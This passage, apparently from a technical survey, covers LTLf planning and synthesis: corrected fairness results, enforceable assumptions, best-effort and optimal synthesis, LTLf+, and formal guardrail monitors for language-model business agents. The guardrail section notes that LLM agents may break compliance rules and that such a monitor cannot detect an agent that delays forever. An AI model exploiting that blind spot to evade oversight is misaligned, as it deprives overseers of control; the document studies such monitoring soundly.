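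This computation takes time quadratic in the number of game states, compared with linear time for strong solutions. De Giacomo and Rubin concluded that fair planning has the same complexity as strong planning, EXPTIME-complete in the domain and 2EXPTIME-complete in the goal. They also stated that if the environment chooses effects at random and gives each possible effect a positive probability, a finite-memory strategy is a fair solution exactly when it succeeds with probability 1.

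### Heads and tails

In 2020, De Giacomo and Rubin corrected these results with Benjamin Aminof of TU Wien. Their paper, *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning in Nondeterministic Domains*, distinguishes state-action fairness from stochastic fairness, which assumes that effects are random with positive but possibly unknown probabilities. The two are interchangeable for final-state goals but not for temporally extended ones.

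Their counterexample has three states and one action, and can be pictured with a coin. The coin is on the table showing heads, on the table showing tails, or in the agent's hand. It starts on the table showing heads. The agent can only alternate between picking it up and tossing it. The goal is to see heads on two consecutive tosses, counting the initial heads as a toss.

If the tosses are random and heads has probability p, two given tosses both show heads with probability p². The probability that none of k separate pairs of tosses shows two heads is (1 − p²)^k. This approaches zero as k grows, so the agent succeeds with probability 1.

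Suppose the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails. Tossing it produces each result infinitely often, so the trace is state-action fair, but two heads never occur in a row. The agent has no other strategy, so the problem has no solution under state-action fairness.

*Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019), a preprint of the correction, explains the difference by the length of the patterns each assumption guarantees. With random effects, any finite sequence of events that is possible again and again will occur with probability 1. State-action fairness guarantees this only for single effects, so it doesn't guarantee a longer pattern such as "heads twice in a row".

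The 2018 algorithm nevertheless returns "keep tossing" as a fair solution. The goal's DFA must track the last toss, so the product splits "in hand" into two states, "in hand after heads" and "in hand after tails". When the coin alternates, a toss from "in hand after heads" always lands tails. The trace reaches that state infinitely often, and heads is possible each time but never occurs, so the trace is unfair in the product and the algorithm ignores it. The same trace is fair in the domain, where "in hand" is a single state.

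Every fair trace of the product is also fair in the domain, but a trace that is fair in the domain may not be fair in the product. The algorithm therefore misses no real solution but may return false ones. Aminof and colleagues prove that, for some goals, choosing a different deterministic automaton doesn't fix this. Stochastic fairness avoids the problem because remembering the last outcome doesn't change the probabilities of the next one.

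The same mistake appears in a 2013 paper by Patrizi, Lipovetzky and Geffner and a 2019 paper by Camacho and McIlraith. Researchers in verification had known since the 1980s that simple fairness conditions don't capture randomness. Aminof, Thomas Ball and Orna Kupferman had noted in 2004 that products may not preserve closely related kinds of fairness.

### Which results stand?

| Assumption about effects | Complexity in the domain | Complexity in the goal | Status of the 2018 algorithm |
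|---|---|---|---|
| none (strong solutions) | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | correct |
| stochastic fairness | EXPTIME-complete | 2EXPTIME-complete | correct, though stated for state-action fairness |
| state-action fairness | EXPTIME-hard, in NEXPTIME | 2EXPTIME-complete | incorrect, replaced in 2020 |

The results on strong solutions are unaffected. So is the argument that plans may need doubly exponential memory, because it doesn't use the product. The stated equivalence between fair solutions and success with probability 1 holds in only one direction. A fair solution with finite memory succeeds with probability 1, but the coin example shows that a strategy can succeed with probability 1 without being a fair solution.

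In *Beyond strong-cyclic*, Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues prove that if a strategy with finite memory succeeds with probability 1, it still does so when the probabilities of the effects change, as long as the same effects remain possible and their probabilities stay above some positive bound. This can fail for strategies with unlimited memory. For example, an agent that repeatedly flips a coin might start a counter at one, add one for each tails, subtract one for each heads, and achieve its goal only when the counter reaches zero. With a fair coin it succeeds with probability 1, but with a coin biased towards tails it may go on forever.

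The 2018 proof that fair planning is 2EXPTIME-hard in the goal also contained an error. De Giacomo and Rubin had added to the domain a counter that stops all actions after slightly more steps than there are states. Every trace is then finite, and therefore fair, so fair and strong solutions coincide. To show that the counter never interrupts a successful plan, they argued that a strong solution visits each state at most once. This is true of strategies without memory, but a temporal goal can require the agent to return to a state, as when a robot must switch a lamp on, off and on again.

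Aminof and colleagues replaced this with a proof that covers all three rows of the table. The agent writes out the computation of an exponential-space alternating Turing machine, and the environment can challenge any position on the tape. If the agent cheats or the machine rejects, the environment can make the goal unreachable within finitely many steps. Neither kind of fairness rules this out, since any finite trace can be extended to a fair one and has positive probability. The domain is the same for every machine and input, so the difficulty comes from the goal alone.

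They also gave a correct algorithm for state-action fairness. Writing fairness as an assumption in the goal formula would need a clause for every transition and lead to triply exponential time in the size of the domain, so they use a Rabin condition, which is a list of pairs (I, F) of sets of states. A trace satisfies the condition if, for at least one pair, some state in I occurs infinitely often and no state in F does. This suits unfair traces, in which some action recurs forever while one of its effects eventually stops occurring. The algorithm combines an automaton for unfair traces with one for the goal and looks for a strategy whose every trace is either unfair or successful, and it correctly finds none for the coin example.

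This lowers the complexity in the domain to NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose positive answers a computer can verify in exponential time given a suitable certificate. The 2020 paper leaves open whether EXPTIME is enough. The algorithm also needs automata on infinite traces, even for LTLf goals, so it loses the simpler determinisation that made finite traces attractive. A designer who can't rule out regular patterns such as strict alternation would still need this algorithm. In their 2023 work on past-based goals, Bonassi and colleagues assume stochastic fairness instead.

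## What does the guarantee depend on, and what if none can be given?

The proof behind a synthesised strategy covers exactly the environments that the model allows. The door robot's proof, for example, assumes that the door never jams twice in a row. The proof's value depends on where that assumption came from and on what the robot can do without it.

### When the model is wrong

Some assumptions are faulty because the agent itself can break them. Suppose a designer expects that nobody will press a certain button and writes the specification "if the button is never pressed, then G", where G is the goal. An agent that can reach the button may press it, which makes the specification true whether or not the agent achieves G.

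In *Planning and Synthesis Under Assumptions* (2018), Aminof, De Giacomo and colleagues exclude such cases by requiring that the environment can enforce every assumption. A formula qualifies only if some environment strategy makes it true whatever the agent does. "The door never jams twice in a row" qualifies because the environment controls the jams, but "the button is never pressed" does not if the agent controls the button. Checking whether a formula qualifies is itself a synthesis problem, in which the agent and the environment swap roles. For robots, typical assumptions describe physical space, such as which rooms a robot can be in after it moves from Room 1. A whole planning domain can also be written as such an assumption.

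The agent's task is then to achieve its goal γ against every environment strategy that enforces ω. Synthesising a strategy for "ω implies γ" still solves this, as in the door example. Such a strategy achieves γ whenever the environment enforces ω. If the agent has no such strategy, the environment has one that guarantees "ω and not γ", because one side always has a winning strategy in these games. That environment strategy enforces ω, so it is one of those the agent must succeed against, and no agent strategy can achieve γ against it.

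An enforceable assumption can still be false. For example, the environment could enforce "the door never jams", but a real door might jam. A robot that relies on this assumption would push once and stop, even if the door were stuck, and the proof of its strategy would still be valid under the assumption. Only someone who knows the door can say whether the assumption holds. Weaker assumptions are safer, but if they are too weak, the agent may have no winning strategy. De Giacomo and Vardi showed in 2016 that synthesis for finite traces remains 2EXPTIME-complete when the agent can't see everything that happens.

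### When no strategy can guarantee the goal

Standard synthesis returns no strategy when a specification is unrealizable. For such cases, Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin's *Best-Effort Synthesis* (2021) compares strategies by the environment strategies against which they achieve the goal. A strategy σ1 dominates σ2 if it succeeds against every environment strategy that σ2 succeeds against. It strictly dominates σ2 if it also succeeds against at least one that defeats σ2. A best-effort strategy is one that no other strategy strictly dominates.

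Suppose a robot must open a door that may stay jammed forever. Never pushing fails in every environment, so any strategy that pushes at least once strictly dominates it. But neither "push until the door opens" nor "wait one step, then push until the door opens" dominates the other, because the environment can react to the robot's behaviour. One possible door jams forever if the robot pushes at step 0 but opens if it waits one step before pushing. Another can be opened only at step 0, so only the first strategy works on it.

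Both are best-effort strategies. In *LTLf Adaptive Synthesis for Multi-Tier Goals in Nondeterministic Domains* (2025), De Giacomo, Gianmarco Parretti and Shufang Zhu characterise such strategies by how they continue after each history. If the agent can guarantee the goal from that point, a best-effort strategy must guarantee it. If the agent can't guarantee the goal but could still achieve it, the strategy must succeed against at least one environment. Suppose a caretaker may come and repair the door permanently. The robot can't guarantee success before the repair, but if it follows a best-effort strategy, it is certain to open the door afterwards.

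A best-effort strategy always exists, and if there are winning strategies, they are exactly the best-effort strategies. Computing a best-effort strategy is 2EXPTIME-complete, as is standard synthesis. *Symbolic LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis* (2023) reduces the problem to DFA games like those used in the 2015 method.

However, the definition is quite permissive. A robot that waits a thousand steps before its first push also follows a best-effort strategy, because some conceivable door opens only if the robot waits that long. Dominance doesn't account for how likely each allowed environment is. A designer who wants the robot to act promptly has to write that into the goal.

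Another response is to give up part of the specification. *Optimal LTLf Synthesis* (Cao, Schewe and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of objectives that the agent can't guarantee all together. In its example, a robot should visit five rooms. One path certainly leads to Room 1. The other leads to a switch, where the environment decides whether the robot can visit Rooms 2 and 3 or Rooms 4 and 5. Under "max-guarantee" synthesis, the robot takes the path to Room 1, because that is the only room it can guarantee in advance. Under "max-observation" synthesis, it takes the path to the switch, because it will visit two rooms either way. An incremental version reconsiders the strategy after every step, so the robot can visit a third room if the opportunity arises.

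Cao and colleagues tested their tool on 1,145 unrealizable specifications from the reactive synthesis competition, each consisting of 2 to 50 formulas joined by "and". With a limit of 300 seconds on a laptop, max-guarantee synthesis solved 1,060 and the three max-observation algorithms each solved between 1,005 and 1,008. A specification counts as solved if the tool finds the best achievable result, even if it satisfies few objectives. Max-observation achieved a higher value than max-guarantee in only 16 cases, so the difference shown in the room example was rare in the tests.

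Dropping an objective is dangerous if it is a safety rule. The designer can give each objective a weight, but enough minor objectives may still outweigh an important one. Cao and colleagues also describe a way to make chosen objectives mandatory and optimise only the rest. If the mandatory objectives are unrealizable together, the designer still gets no strategy, as in standard synthesis.

### Safety after the task is over

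On a finite trace, "always" means "until the trace ends", and the agent decides when it ends. Suppose a courier robot must deliver a parcel and never block a fire exit. The robot satisfies the LTLf formula "eventually *deliver*, and always not *blocked*" once it has delivered the parcel without blocking the exit, even if it then parks in front of the exit.

LTLf+, the extension to infinite traces by Aminof and colleagues, avoids this by stating which finite prefixes of an infinite trace must satisfy an LTLf formula Φ. It has four ways of doing so:

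| Formula | Prefixes that must satisfy Φ | What the agent must do in the DFA for Φ | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∃Φ | at least one | reach an accepting state once | the courier delivers |
| ∀Φ | all | be in an accepting state after every step | the courier never blocks the exit |
| ∀∃Φ | infinitely many | return to accepting states forever | the courier keeps returning to its charger |
| ∃∀Φ | all but finitely many | eventually stay in accepting states | the courier eventually stays at its charger |

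An ordinary LTLf task corresponds to ∃Φ, so the faulty courier specification is ∃(◇*deliver* ∧ □¬*blocked*), in which a single prefix has to satisfy both parts. The designer probably meant ∃(◇*deliver*) ∧ ∀(□¬*blocked*), which requires one delivery and an exit that stays clear forever.

The synthesis algorithm builds a DFA for each finite-trace formula and runs the DFAs side by side. Only the winning condition refers to infinity, but this makes the game harder to solve than one about reaching an accepting state. Solving it takes time polynomial in the number of game states but exponential in the number of finite-trace formulas. Verification is also harder for LTLf+ than for LTL. Checking whether a given system satisfies a formula is EXPSPACE-complete for LTLf+, so it can take exponential memory, but PSPACE-complete for LTL.

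Hausmann, Zhu and colleagues (2025) presented the first solvers in *Emerson-Lei and Manna-Pnueli Games for LTLf+ and PPLTL+ Synthesis*. In a small planning domain, a robot had to visit place A and then place B, either once or infinitely often. The solvers handled the infinite version within a few milliseconds, and an LTLf tool did the same for the finite version. One solver converts every condition into a statement about what happens infinitely often. The other treats "once" and "always" conditions separately, which leads to simpler games. The second was faster on counters and on formulas that mix conditions, but slower on formulas with only "once" conditions.

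Many specifications need only the first two rows of the table. In *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations*, De Giacomo, Hagemeier and colleagues (2026) point out that 25 of the 55 patterns in a well-known collection combine only "once" and "always" conditions. For these, the game can be solved in time linear in its size. Their implementation of the linear-time algorithm performed poorly because it had to convert the game into a much larger representation first. Simpler algorithms with worse theoretical bounds performed about as well as LTLf synthesis. Both papers measured scaling only on realizable specifications, namely counters and regularly built formulas, so the results give little evidence of how quickly the solvers detect an unrealizable one.

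### Guardrails for agents that nobody synthesised

Synthesis proves guarantees about the strategies it constructs, but agents built on language models get their behaviour from training. *Agentic Business Process Management* (Calvanese, Casciani and colleagues, 2026), a manifesto De Giacomo co-wrote, warns that such agents may break compliance rules, disregard social norms or harm the business, and that their uncertain behaviour is hard to test and debug. It proposes "framed autonomy", in which agents choose their own actions within explicit limits.

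De Giacomo and colleagues formalise this idea as guardrails in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management*. A monitor checks whether any allowed strategy could have produced the agent's behaviour so far. At the first step where none could, the monitor reports a violation and attributes it to the agent.

In the expense example, suppose the traveller assumes that the manager rejects every internal claim, while the handler approves well-documented customer-facing claims and returns the rest for resubmission. The traveller's allowed strategies then always choose "customer-facing". If the traveller chooses "internal", the monitor reports a violation, although the process permits both labels. A rule about traces alone would not detect this violation, because the choice is wrong only given what the manager and handler are expected to do.

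This guardrail also shows how easy it is to omit an assumption. The formulas let the environment decide how good the documents are after each resubmission, so a badly documented claim could be returned and resubmitted forever. The traveller can guarantee approval only if we also assume that the documents eventually improve.

Instead of relying on fixed assumptions about one another, each agent can also assume that the others follow best-effort strategies for their own goals. For example, either rejecting a poorly documented claim or asking for resubmission satisfies the handler's goal, so the handler has no reason to prefer resubmission. The traveller therefore sends well-documented claims to the handler and poorly documented ones to the manager, who might approve them. The algorithm computes the allowed strategies by repeatedly removing every agent's dominated strategies until nothing changes.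 This gives each agent a unique largest set of strategies. If the agents had to guarantee their goals instead of doing their best, there might be several incompatible solutions or none.

Finding the strategies is 2EXPTIME-complete, whether one agent controls the whole process or each agent decides for itself. Building the monitor is also 2EXPTIME-complete in the size of the process and the goals, but once built, the monitor runs in time linear in the length of the history. De Giacomo and colleagues prove these results for LTL on infinite traces and expect simpler constructions for LTLf. They present no implementation and assume that every agent sees everything that happens.

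A monitor of this kind can't detect an agent that delays forever. The handler must eventually approve a well-documented claim, but the process allows the handler to do nothing at any step. After any finite delay, the handler could still be following an allowed strategy that approves the claim next, so the monitor never reports a violation. An organisation that wants to detect delays has to set a deadline in the specification.

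A restraining bolt runs a DFA for an LTLf or LDLf rule alongside a learning agent to determine when the agent earns extra rewards. These rewards influence which strategy the agent learns, whereas the monitor checks the agent's moves without changing how it learns.

### Generating a solution and checking it

De Giacomo prefers synthesis to verification partly because no engineer is available in the field to repair a faulty program. A reasoning model could take the engineer's place by proposing a program, having a verification tool check it, and trying again after each failure. A program that passes the check has the same guarantee as a synthesised one, because the proof doesn't depend on how the program was produced.

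*Natural Synthesis* (2026) reports that large reasoning models can outperform conventional synthesis tools. It concerns hardware circuits and LTL on infinite traces, so its result doesn't carry over directly to LTLf, where determinisation is easier. In theory, checking a system is easier than synthesising one, since LTL model checking is only PSPACE-complete. This advantage disappears for LTL formulas that only a system of doubly exponential size can satisfy.

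Circuit specifications often have a parameter, such as the number of devices that share a connection. Conventional tools can fix the parameter and translate the specification into ordinary LTL. A reasoning model might recognise a design that works for every value, but checking the design with four devices doesn't show that it works with five. Each value needs its own check unless someone proves the general case.

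Synthesis algorithms and reasoning models differ most when a specification has no solution. Given enough time and memory, a complete synthesis algorithm eventually determines that no strategy exists. A reasoning model may fail a hundred times even when a solution exists. To prove that there is none, the model would have to propose a certificate of unrealizability like SynKit's, and a tool would have to check it. Without such a certificate, a deployed agent can't tell whether to keep searching or fall back on a best-effort strategy.

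The two approaches can also be combined. According to *Natural Synthesis*, the tool SemML uses neural methods in a heuristic search. If the search remains exhaustive, a poor neural suggestion slows it down but cannot make the answer wrong.

### What the formula leaves out

None of these methods can prove that the formula expresses what people want. If a specification is too strict, the tool often exposes the mistake by reporting that the specification is unrealizable. If it is too weak, the tool still returns a strategy with a valid proof, and the designer may notice the mistake only when the robot does something unwanted, such as parking in front of a fire exit.

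The expense process contains a mistake of this kind. Its formulas include the traveller's chosen label and the quality of the documents, but not whether the trip was actually for a customer. The traveller's only goal is approval. If the manager rejects every internal claim, the guardrail requires the traveller to label every trip customer-facing, even when the trip is internal.
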